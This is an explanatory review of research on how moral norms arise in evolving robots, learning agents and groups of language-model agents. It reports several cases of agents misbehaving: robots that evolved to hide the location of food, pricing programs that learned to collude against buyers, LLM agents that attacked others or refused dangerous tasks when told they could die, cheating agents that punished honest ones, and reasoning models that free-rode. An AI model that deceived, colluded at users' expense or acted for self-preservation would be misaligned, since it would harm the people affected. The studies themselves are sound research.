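Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) ran the largest survey of this kind, *The Moral Machine experiment*. Visitors to their website saw a driverless car about to crash and chose whom it should spare. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally.

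The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. Almost 493,000 visitors also answered questions about themselves. None of the six characteristics the researchers examined, such as sex, income or religiosity, reversed any of the nine preferences.

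Countries differed more in the strength of their preferences. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters that roughly matched geography and culture. Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed* reports that the preference for the young was weaker in the "eastern" cluster, which includes many Asian countries.

Even the shared preferences would be an awkward guide for a machine. Visitors tended to spare executives over homeless people, though this effect was weaker than the preference for the young. A German government commission had ruled a year earlier that cars must not choose between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the survey's strong preference for sparing the young. The visitors also chose to take part, and their answers affected no one. The survey is good evidence of what millions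 of internet users prefer in an imaginary crash, but not that a car acting on those preferences would be right or that the people it sacrificed would accept them.

### Shared themes and local terms

Despite this variation, cultures agree on some moral norms. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting prior possession. The records came from over 600 sources, according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*. Wherever the records included a moral judgement of these behaviours, it was positive. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world.

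A bottom-up learner that picked up only these themes would learn a lot about people, but not how much each theme counts when they conflict. A judge who gives her brother a light sentence is helping kin, but most people in countries with independent courts would want her removed. Several of the themes can also lead people to hurt outsiders. Soldiers who raid a neighbouring village may be brave, loyal to their group and obedient to their superiors.

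The themes also don't settle the details that people depend on every day. Anagnou and Salge recount an example from the economist H. Peyton Young, who in 1996 discussed survey data on landowners and farm labourers in more than 300 Indian villages. Contracts to share the harvest are common, partly because they spread the risk of a bad year between landowner and labourer. Almost everybody within a village used the same shares, but the shares differed between villages, even ones with similar soil, rainfall and sizes of landholding. A newcomer could not work out what a labourer was due from the conditions and the general principle alone.

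Suppose that labourers get half the crop in one village and two-thirds in the next. A machine that learned in the first village and then managed a farm in the second would cheat its labourers by local standards if it kept giving them half. Pooling examples from both villages could be worse, because the machine might settle on the average, about 58%, which would be wrong in both places.

The same problem arises with manners. Anagnou and Salge cite a study of how close people in 42 countries like strangers to stand. People in warmer countries tend to stand closer, but Hungarians differ markedly from people in neighbouring Slovakia and Ukraine, which have similar climates. A delivery robot therefore could not work out the right distance from temperature alone.

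Because norms differ between these societies, a bottom-up learner needs examples from the people it will deal with, has to notice when it has moved among people with different norms, and cannot fill the gaps from general principles alone. Machines may still be able to learn moral norms, since children in every one of these societies do. The differences also don't imply that all norms are equally good. The designer must also decide what the machine should do when the people it serves follow different norms. The landowner and the labourer might come from different villages, and no number of examples from either village would settle whose shares to use.

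### Learning today's mistakes

Norms differ between periods as well as places. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, argue that machines that reflect present norms may help keep those norms in place. Companies have a commercial reason to build such machines, because people tend to trust systems that make the judgements they expect. Users may then leave moral decisions to the machines, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to decide a medical dilemma for them. The more users do this, the less they will hear from campaigners and neighbours who might have changed their minds.

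Kenward and Sinclair compare this with "frozen accidents" in English employment law. Some rules written for masters and servants suit modern employers and employees badly but remain in force, partly because later laws were built on them. A learned moral standard could become just as hard to remove once many other systems relied on it.

Claiming that norms might get stuck in a bad place requires some idea of what better norms would be. Kenward and Sinclair offer a modest test, which counts a change in values as progress if it makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering substantially less likely without increasing human rights violations. They apply it to climate change and the loss of species. Most Europeans say they care about the environment as much as they care about other people, but few live that way. A machine that learned from what people buy would learn the weaker concern for the environment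 reflected in their purchases, and its advice could reassure them that they were already doing enough.

Kenward and Sinclair see two difficulties with the obvious remedy of giving machines better values than ours. Engineers would have to choose those values, and nobody has given them the authority to do so. People might also reject the machines' advice, because they often resent those who seem to claim moral superiority. The evidence for this resentment comes from studies of how people react to one another, so applying it to machines is a guess. Kenward and Sinclair also suggest building systems that support human decisions without computing moral values. That would be difficult if Sharadin is right that developers cannot avoid taking sides, since even a tool that only lists the effects of a decision has to leave some of them out.

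They acknowledge that they can't say how large the risk is, because few machines were making moral decisions at the time of writing. They also acknowledge that machines with progressive values might sometimes help. Retraining a machine is also easier than reforming a legal system, though somebody first has to notice that the old norm was a mistake.

Children inherit their elders' mistakes too, but norms have improved. Some people raised to accept slavery came to oppose it because the suffering they saw moved them, or because it contradicted their other beliefs. A machine trained on the writings of their time would also have had the abolitionists' arguments in its training data, but only as a minority view.

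## Experiments with evolving programs, robots and reward-driven agents

Researchers have run experiments in which agents start with no norms and, unlike children, cannot learn them from others who already have them. The researchers decide how agents score points and how the scores shape later behaviour, then let the process run.

### A norm that needs punishers

The political scientist Robert Axelrod published an influential experiment of this kind in 1986, and Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt it to test whether its results held. Each of twenty agents regularly gets a chance to defect. If it does, it gains 3 points and each of the other 19 loses 1. Each time, there is a known probability that any given agent will notice.

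Each agent inherits two traits, boldness and vengefulness. Boldness is the risk of detection it will accept, so an agent with a boldness of 4/7 defects whenever the risk is below 4/7. Vengefulness is how often it punishes a defector it has noticed. With each punishment, the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2. After four rounds, agents that scored well above the average leave two offspring, those that scored well below it leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations continue to introduce variation in both traits.

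A vengeful agent loses 2 points each time it punishes another, while agents that don't punish lose nothing and leave more offspring. Vengefulness therefore tends to decline, and once it is low enough, bold agents score higher. Axelrod ran the simulation only five times, for 100 generations each, and saw three different outcomes, but he correctly concluded that the norm against defecting would usually collapse. If every agent defects in every round, each gains 3 points from its own defection and loses 19 from everyone else's, a net loss of 16, whereas all would have scored 0 if none had defected. Selection depends on how agents score relative to one another, so it can favour a trait that makes the whole population worse off.

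Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents also punish those who notice a defection but don't punish it. The norm held in all five runs. Galan and Izquierdo repeated the experiment 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm's success contributes to its collapse. When agents are barely bold, they defect only when others are very unlikely to notice. An agent that does notice and ignores the defection will probably go unpunished too, so forgiving agents avoid losing points by punishing others, and they become more common. In periods when nobody defects, vengefulness has no effect on anyone's score, so it can drift to a low level by chance before the next defection.

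The result also depended on details that Axelrod had chosen rather arbitrarily. In each round an agent could gain at most 3 points by defecting, but could lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut both the metanorm's punishments and the points agents lost by imposing them to a tenth of their original size. It also collapsed quickly under one of the other reasonable rules they tried for choosing which agents reproduce. Raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10, however, made the norm survive in almost all runs, because agents defected a little more often and those that failed to punish were therefore easier to catch.

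A developer who had watched this population behave well for 100 generations could reasonably have expected the good behavior to continue, but would probably have been wrong.

### Who gets the help

In 2006 Axelrod and Ross Hammond studied a population of agents that could help some neighbours and not others. The agents live on a grid, and each has a visible colour and one of four strategies for choosing whom to help. Helping a neighbour lowers an agent's own chance of reproducing and raises the neighbour's chance by more. Offspring inherit their parent's colour and strategy, and settle nearby.

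| Strategy | Helps its own colour | Helps other colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric | Yes | No |
| Humanitarian | Yes | Yes |
| Selfish | No | No |
| Traitorous | No | Yes |

Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev, who re-analysed the model, report that ethnocentric strategies came to dominate the others from a neutral start. The colours mean nothing in themselves, but offspring settle close to their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour is more likely to be a relative with the same strategy. Agents that help only their own colour therefore mostly help other helpers, and they give neighbours of a different colour no help, however those neighbours behave.

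Hammond and Axelrod argued that favouring one's own group allowed agents to sustain cooperation within it. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, removed the groups from their model and found that more cooperation evolved. Bausch also found that the original results were sensitive to changes in the model. Hammond and Axelrod's experiment therefore shows that favouritism can evolve under minimal conditions, but not that cooperation needs it. This matters for machines because programs could easily identify one another by a digital label that humans lack. Bausch's result gives some reason to think that designers could withhold such labels without losing the cooperation.

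Kinship has clearer effects. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, evolved groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the points it earned or share them equally among the other seven. A simple neural network steered each robot and determined whether it shared, and 33 "genes" set the strengths of the network's 33 connections. The more points a robot had, including any shared by others, the more likely it was to pass on its genes.

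The researchers set how closely related the robots in each group of eight were by choosing how many were copies of one another. Eight copies of one robot had a relatedness of 1, eight robots picked at random had a relatedness of 0, and mixtures fell in between. They also varied the value of a shared item, and tested 25 combinations of relatedness and value, each in 20 separate populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations. The experiments ran in a physics simulation because breeding real robots for that long was not feasible, but the team had shown earlier that controllers evolved this way behave similarly in real robots.

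Sharing spread in every case where Hamilton's rule predicted it would. Robots with no relatives in their group hardly shared at all, even when an item was worth 100 times as much to the others as to the robot that found it. Their companions lost out because any robot that shared left fewer descendants, not because of any hostility. A person in the arena would have been in the same position as an unrelated robot.

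The robots in this experiment could not remember past encounters, so they could not repay one another. Neither could the first robots in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*. When paired with random partners, these robots evolved to help less often than they would have by accident, a baseline the researchers measured by making the partner invisible. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often.

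Robots may still work together when each of them gains by it. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes robots that evolved to cooperate in pushing tokens when every token in the arena was too heavy for one robot to move. When the arena also contained light tokens, unrelated robots evolved to collect those alone because they gained more that way, while related robots continued to move the heavy ones together.

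Designers can avoid some of this by changing what each robot gains. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, a swarm does better at its user's task when each robot's interest is closer to the group's welfare. The user benefits because the user chose the task, so the experiment differs somewhat from letting robots evolve their own ethics.

### Robots that learned to keep quiet

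Competition can also change what agents tell each other. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source that looked alike from a distance. A robot gained a point for each unit of time it spent near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could flash a blue light that the others could see. The researchers divided 1,000 robots into groups of ten and bred from the top-scoring 20% overall.

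At first the robots flashed their blue lights at random. As they became better at finding food and staying there, more of the flashing came from around the food, and other robots evolved to head for blue light. This was bad for the robots already feeding, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food and they sometimes pushed one another away. Within about 50 generations, the robots were flashing less near the food than near the poison. In the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near the food.

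The robots still searching for food did worse because those that had found it did not signal where it was. Nobody had programmed the robots to conceal anything, and a network with 33 connections is too small to plan a deception. The concealment evolved because robots that gave away the food's location scored lower.

The concealment never became complete, however. About 11% of the robots in the last generations still flashed more than half the time they were near food. As the light became less informative, other robots responded to it less, so flashing near food became less of a disadvantage and the pressure to hide weakened. This is little reassurance for people who rely on signals from competing machines, because the signals ended up carrying only a little information, much less than honest flashing would have provided.

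### Agents that recognise intentions and make commitments

The robots above had very simple minds. Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues have studied whether more sophisticated agents would cooperate more. In *The Carousel of Ethical Machinery*, the agents are sets of rules for playing a game, and selection works through imitation. An agent compares its results with another's and, with some probability, copies the strategy of the more successful one. Strategies that score well therefore spread without agents reproducing.

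Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, summarise experiments in which the researchers gave agents in such populations the ability to recognise others' intentions, make commitments, or apologise. Each ability made cooperation more likely to emerge, both alone and in combination with the others.

The usual prisoner's dilemma shows why commitment can have this effect. Suppose two agents agree to cooperate, and an agent that breaks the agreement must give 3 points to a partner that kept it. If the partner keeps the agreement, an agent gets 3 points for keeping it too and 5 − 3 = 2 points for breaking it. If the partner breaks the agreement, the agent gets 0 + 3 = 3 points for keeping it and 1 point for breaking it too. Keeping the agreement is better in both cases, provided that something enforces the penalty.

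This is good evidence that evolution can favour cooperation among non-relatives, and that greater intelligence can help. It also gives some support to the expectation that advanced machines will get on well with one another. But the benefit goes to the parties to the agreement. Pereira describes morality as something a population needs so that its members' behaviour benefits "every deserving one", and the imitation process doesn't determine who counts as deserving. Two sellers could use the same compensation payment to hold each other to a high price. Pereira also notes that computers have already developed both altruism and deception without instruction, which fits the two robot experiments.

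### What pointless rules are good for

Reward can produce norms within an agent's own lifetime. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to study how a group of agents comes to follow and enforce rules. An earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020), describes the setting. Agents gather berries, some of which are poisonous, but the poison acts only after a delay. An agent has eaten many other things by the time it falls ill, so it has trouble learning which berry made it ill.

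Making the poisonous berry taboo solves this problem. If other agents punish anyone who eats the berry, the punishment comes soon enough for the agent to connect it with eating, and the taboo protects the agents as well as restraining them.

Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made the agents learn more quickly and reliably to punish violations and to obey. With this "silly rule", they also achieved better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. The skill of enforcing one rule carries over to another, so a pointless rule can strengthen a useful one. The drawback was that agents were also punished for eating harmless food.

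*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had reached a similar conclusion mathematically, that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs if the rules are no burden to follow. A silly rule gives members an easy way to see whether others still enforce rules. If people scold a man for wearing the wrong hat, a newcomer can guess that they would also object to theft.

These results suggest an answer to the worry that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. Some of the arbitrary norms that machines develop might help them keep the useful ones. But "harmless" in the berry experiment means harmless to the agents. A taboo on sharing food with outsiders could give them as much practice at enforcement as a taboo on a harmless berry, and their scores wouldn't include the outsiders' losses.

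### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

The clearest case of agents cooperating at someone else's expense is the pricing experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In the basic version, two identical sellers set prices simultaneously in repeated rounds, and each seller's reward is its own profit. Buyers exist only as a formula that gives each seller's sales at any pair of prices. They can buy less or switch sellers, but they can't complain to a regulator.

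Each seller is a Q-learning program, which means that it learns by filling in a table. The rows are situations, in this case the prices that both sellers charged in recent rounds, and the columns are the prices it could charge next. Each entry estimates the profit that will follow, in this round and later ones, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates one entry:

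new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the weight on the next round. Suppose the old estimate is 100, the seller has just made a profit of 6, and the best estimate for the new situation is 110. With α at 0.1 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 90 + 0.1 × (6 + 104.5), or about 101. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random price.

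The programs begin with no knowledge of the market and cannot communicate. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each version of the market, each lasting until the programs' behaviour settled. The programs learned to charge high prices, typically somewhat below what a monopolist would charge. When one seller undercut the other, a price war followed, and then both gradually returned to the high prices.

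A hypothetical example shows why the threat of a price war discourages both sellers from cutting prices. Suppose each earns 9 per round at the high price and would earn 6 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 13 in that round, but only 5, 7 and 8 in the next three while prices recover. It earns 33 over the four rounds, compared with 36 if it had kept its price high. Restraint is profitable for each seller because the other reciprocates, and buyers pay for the extra profit.

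High prices alone would not have shown that the programs were colluding, so Calvano and colleagues also examined their strategies. In a 2008 study by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak, similar programs restricted their output, which raises prices, even when they had no memory of what rivals had done. Programs without that memory cannot punish rivals, so they may have failed to learn how to compete rather than learned to collude. The difference matters in practice because a firm would soon replace software that loses money through bad learning, but has good reason to keep software that profits from collusion.

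The programs still colluded after most of the changes the researchers made. Collusion weakened with more competitors but was still substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers differed from one another and when chance affected the market. Competition law would struggle to respond because it typically targets explicit agreements between firms, and these programs never make one.

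The main reservation is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning, although prices began to rise much earlier. A run of 300,000 rounds would take more than 800 years if sellers changed prices once a day, or about seven months if they changed them every minute. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know what programs that learn slowly and explore widely eventually learn, so they chose programs of that kind. They describe their conclusions as tentative. No theorem guarantees that several Q-learning programs will settle on stable strategies when they learn against each other, because each keeps changing the problem that the others face.

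### Putting morality into the reward

A designer who doesn't like what agents learn from self-interested rewards can change the reward. Tennant and colleagues favour this hybrid design, in which the reward encodes a moral principle and the agent learns how to act on it.

One option is a utilitarian reward, which counts the other player's points as well as the agent's own. With the usual payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's reward becomes:

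| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Agent defects | 5 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating now brings a higher reward whatever the other player does, so an agent that learns properly will cooperate. The designer doesn't have to foresee every situation or write a rule for it. Tennant and colleagues argue that stating the values directly this way also reduces the risk of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer wanted.

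The table also shows that this agent can be exploited. Over ten rounds against a player that always defects, it scores no points while the other player scores 50. It keeps cooperating because its reward is 5 per round for cooperating and only 2 for defecting. The agent's owner bears the loss, and an owner who kept only profitable agents would soon get rid of this one. A reward based on duty could avoid this by subtracting points only when the agent defects against a partner who has just cooperated. The agent would then learn not to betray cooperators but could still protect itself from cheats.

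Other designs give the agent less freedom. Tennant and colleagues describe one in which a "normative supervisor" uses formal logic about duties and permissions to check the actions an agent is considering, and removes those that would break a norm. If every action would break a norm, the supervisor offers a more relaxed set of actions, which avoids the paralysis of the robot in Asimov's story. The supervisor works both while the agent learns and after it goes into use.

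Designers can also change the society around the agent instead of its reward. For example, researchers have let agents choose their partners, or have used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing what position in society they will hold. Such mechanisms may lead self-interested agents to learn moral behaviour on their own, but only if somebody controls the environment and keeps the mechanism in place.

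More recent work applies moral rewards to language models. Researchers fine-tuned a model to play selfishly, and it could unlearn the selfish strategy when they then rewarded it for behaving morally. Tennant and colleagues conclude from this and the other cases that hybrid methods can produce agents that learn moral policies in social settings. They leave open which morality to choose and who should choose it.

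That choice includes whose interests the reward counts. If Calvano's two sellers were given a utilitarian reward that adds up both their profits, each would gain from anything that enriched the other. Their best joint result is the monopoly price, which is even higher than the price they reached when each pursued its own profit. In the game's terms the sellers would have become more moral, but buyers would pay more. Counting buyers' losses in the reward would push prices down instead, so a seller would be unlikely to choose that reward voluntarily.

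So a moral reward can reliably lead an agent to favour a stated principle if the agent learns well, its training situations resemble those it will meet later, and the reward formula includes everyone the agent affects. Any benefit to humans depends on the person who wrote the formula, and someone else could use the same method to train an agent that serves only its owner.

### From toy worlds to real systems

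Because these experiments are small, researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can use the results to refute general claims, including pessimistic ones. In Waibel's experiment, robots that were related to each other gave their food away, which refutes the claim that selection for personal success can never produce altruism.

These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often real machines would become generous. Waibel's team could have raised the proportion of generous populations by testing more groups of clones, or lowered it by testing more groups of strangers. Nobody knows what mixture of relatedness, rewards and opportunities to punish would match a future economy full of AI systems.

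It is just as hard to judge how long a norm would last outside a simulation. Axelrod's metanorm looked secure after 100 generations and usually failed in the long run, but Galan and Izquierdo point out that a generation in such a model has no set length in real time. A norm that lasts for 100 generations could protect people for a lifetime if each generation represents a year, but it might be gone within a few months if each represents one overnight update to a population of programs.

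## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The robots and pricing programs described above began with no experience of anyone's norms. A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps with memory, tools or contact with other agents, and it begins with habits learned from human writing. If a group of these agents starts to share, cheat or punish, they may have developed the behaviour among themselves, or each may have brought it from training.

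### Three tests for a norm

Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that researchers can run on any group of agents without knowing how the agents think. To test for regularity, a researcher checks whether the agents' behaviour becomes more alike. To test for social maintenance, the researcher removes the agents' power over one another's stakes, as described above. A pattern that survives this change may still count as a norm if the same group enforced it earlier, since people often keep following a rule that nobody enforces any more.

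To test for multiple equilibria, the researcher runs the group many times from similar starting conditions and checks whether it settles on different behaviour in different runs. High-speed share trading fails this test because firms in every such market move towards the highest speed that technology allows. Firms earn more if they react to prices faster than their rivals. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. The pressure on each firm comes from the other firms, but none of them can punish a rival for being fast. Anagnou and Salge call such a pattern "social scaffolding" because the structure of the competition fixes the outcome.

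The difference affects how a group's behavior can be changed. A group with a norm could have settled on something else, so a different start might be enough to produce a better result. The trading race would begin again after any fresh start, so to end it a regulator would have to change the market itself, for example by processing orders in batches so that a millisecond's lead gives no advantage.

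### Stakes from the prompt and stakes from training

An experimenter can give agents a stake by telling them in the prompt, the text that sets up the model's task, to collect as many points as possible. Much of what the agents do is then predictable from the payoffs.

Models also inherit stakes through training, either because people in the training text acted as if something mattered or because fine-tuning rewarded the models for acting that way. Anagnou and Salge call these "emulated" stakes. Their main example is a 2025 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own and then showed it several other participants all giving the same wrong answer. The model often switched to that answer, although nobody had told it to agree with the group. The other participants were only lines of text and could not reward or punish anyone, so this was not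 a norm. The model might have taken their answers as evidence. But a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues used questions with no correct answer, and five of the six models tested also conformed for social reasons. For instance, they agreed with their peers more often in named ballots than in secret ones.

Some inherited tendencies could affect people directly. Laurito and colleagues asked language models to choose between human-written and machine-written versions of product descriptions, research abstracts and film summaries. The models chose the machine-written versions more often than human raters did. If companies used models like these to choose suppliers, a supplier who wrote her own product descriptions could lose business to a competitor who used a language model.

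In another simulation, Masumori and Ikegami told agents that they would die if their energy ran out. Several models mostly refused tasks that required crossing a lethal zone. Agents running on the strongest models attacked others at rates of over 80% under extreme scarcity. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the models had picked up the negative associations of death from human writing, but they regard this evidence as weaker than the evidence on conformity.

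The stakes that agents inherit from training are likely to matter most outside the laboratory, where they rarely have a score. Anagnou and Salge imagine an agent that buys supplies for a firm. Its instructions are to get a good deal, but its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent. How it balances the two depends on its training, so experiments that put the payoffs in the prompt can't show how thousands of such agents would treat each other or the firms' customers.

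### Agreeing on a name

The simplest experiments concern conventions that harm nobody. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24 copies of the same model. In each meeting, each agent chose one of ten letters as a name. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five meetings, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group.

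With each of the four models tested, the whole group came to use a single letter. Larger groups of up to 200 agents also agreed. But the groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and these letters differed between models.

To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. In thousands of trials, no model's first choice showed a significant preference, yet groups settled on one letter more often than the other. With Llama 3.1, an agent that had just matched its partner almost always kept its letter, and one that had failed to match almost always switched. After two failures, however, an agent that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Each extra M made the next agent more likely to meet a partner using M, so the imbalance grew until every agent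 used M.

A developer who checked only an agent's first choice would therefore have found no bias. The same could happen with choices that matter more than letters, such as which job applicants a group of agents comes to favour.

The researchers also tested how easily a settled convention could change by adding agents that always used the other letter. These agents had to make up 2% of the group to convert everyone else in one case and 67% in another, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. A small group of reformers might therefore rescue some groups of agents from a bad norm, but attackers could destroy a good one just as easily.

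Anagnou and Salge classify the shared letter as a norm. The agents could affect one another's scores, and different runs ended with different letters, though the bias makes the difference between runs weaker evidence. But the points came from the prompt, so the experiment shows that language models can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but not which norms they would form for their own reasons.

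### When larger groups become predictable

The same team then studied the effect of group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), using eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "her" and "his". Because running thousands of language models at once would have cost too much, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history of up to five meetings (1,365 histories in all) and gave these probabilities to simple simulated agents.

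Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Groups based on two of the models settled on "her" and groups based on the other two on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same tendencies.

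As the groups grew, the favoured word won more often. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs in the smallest groups shown and in every run in the largest. A word that gets ahead by luck in the first few meetings can take over a small group, but luck tends to average out in a large one, so a slight imbalance is enough to decide the outcome. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time produces a majority of heads in about 53% of sets of 11 tosses, but in about 98% of sets of 10,001.

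Above a certain group size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the convention no longer counts as a norm in larger groups, because repeated runs always end the same way.

Predictability would help a regulator who could test groups at their real size, although a predictable outcome can still be bad for people. But a company that tested 24 agents might see a mixture of outcomes and then release 10,000 agents that always produced the same one. The finding matters for places where many copies of a few models interact, such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Real networks differ from the groups in these experiments, however, because every agent in the experiments used the same model and met partners at random.

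### Generosity over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would learn to give something up for others, which agreeing on a word does not require. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they form pairs, and one member of each pair may give units to the other, who receives twice as many. An agent that gives away 5 of its 10 units keeps 5, and its partner then has 20. If every giver always gave everything, the agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units each, but any single agent can do better in the short run by keeping what it has.

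No two agents meet twice, so a gift can benefit the giver only through reputation. The giver sees what share of the recipient's units the recipient gave away last time, and what the recipient's earlier partner had given before that, going back at most three rounds.

Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game over ten generations. Each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy before playing. After each generation, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The resulting norms are evolved ethics, passed on through written advice instead of genes.

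The average wealth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents rose over the generations, while that of GPT-4o agents fell. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed little lasting improvement, and in several runs their cooperation grew and then crashed. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned an opening gift of 20%, and one from the tenth generation planned 6%. A first-generation Claude agent planned to open with 40%, and a tenth-generation one with 62%. The later Claude agent also had elaborate rules for giving less to anyone who had been stingy.

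Individual runs varied widely around the average. Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times, and two of the five Claude groups never developed much cooperation. In those two, the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its units, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group that starts below some level of generosity may inevitably end up defecting. Five runs are too few to locate such a threshold, but the possibility is worrying because a difference of three percentage points at the start would be easy to overlook.

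The researchers had told every agent to maximise its own units, so the models must have diverged because of their training rather than their instructions. Training may have given some models more concern for others, a better grasp of how reputation works, or more optimistic expectations about what the other agents would do. Any of these would lead an agent to give more in this game, but only the first would make it generous to someone whose opinion of it didn't matter.

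### When cheats punish the honest

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, let agents argue about right and wrong. Seven GPT-4 agents each either took a test honestly for about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. They then saw who had cheated and discussed it. During the discussion, any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. The prompt gave each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness, the two traits from Axelrod's norms game.

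The researchers ran the game ten times with groups that were both bold and vengeful. In two of these runs, almost everyone cheated, and the others punished agents that had punished cheating. According to Horiguchi and colleagues, the others regarded punishing cheats as "behavior that disrupted order". In two more runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. In another two, nobody punished anyone.

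These agents had learned from text in which people overwhelmingly condemn cheating, yet they enforced a norm that protected cheating. This illustrates Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour. However, the result depended on a prompt that made the agents bold and vengeful, and groups with low levels of either trait seldom punished anyone. The experiment also used only one model, which is now several generations old.

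Horiguchi and colleagues then replaced the two numbers with personality descriptions of about ten words, and let the descriptions of successful agents spread over 40 generations. In two of the five trials the cheats soon disappeared, but in another a large proportion of the agents were still cheating. Although every group used the same model and rules, anyone who relied on the test scores, such as a patient choosing a doctor, would have been well served by some groups and badly served by another.

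### Reasoning models that free-ride

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how ordinary language models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, cooperate in groups. Seven agents played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

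If all seven share one pot, an agent that puts in 20 tokens gets back 20 × 1.6 / 7, or about 4.6, from its own contribution, so it loses about 15.4 tokens while the other six gain about 27.4 between them. If every agent contributes all 20 tokens, each ends up with 32 instead of 20. In every round the agents also chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not.

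| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ordinary | 18.7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary | 14.9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 14.3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 13.7 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 5 |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 1 |
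| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 5 |

People in an earlier version of the game contributed an average of 18.3 tokens. Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. In one round, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

The results of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues support their conclusion that better reasoning does not automatically bring cooperation. The stronger idea in their title, that reasoning corrupts, is doubtful. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, its average contribution went up. However, the highest reasoning setting was tested in only one run, and about 30% of the contributions in that run were 5 tokens or less. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so some other feature of its training could explain the difference. The experiment ended in March 2025, and its results may not apply to current models, most of which reason.

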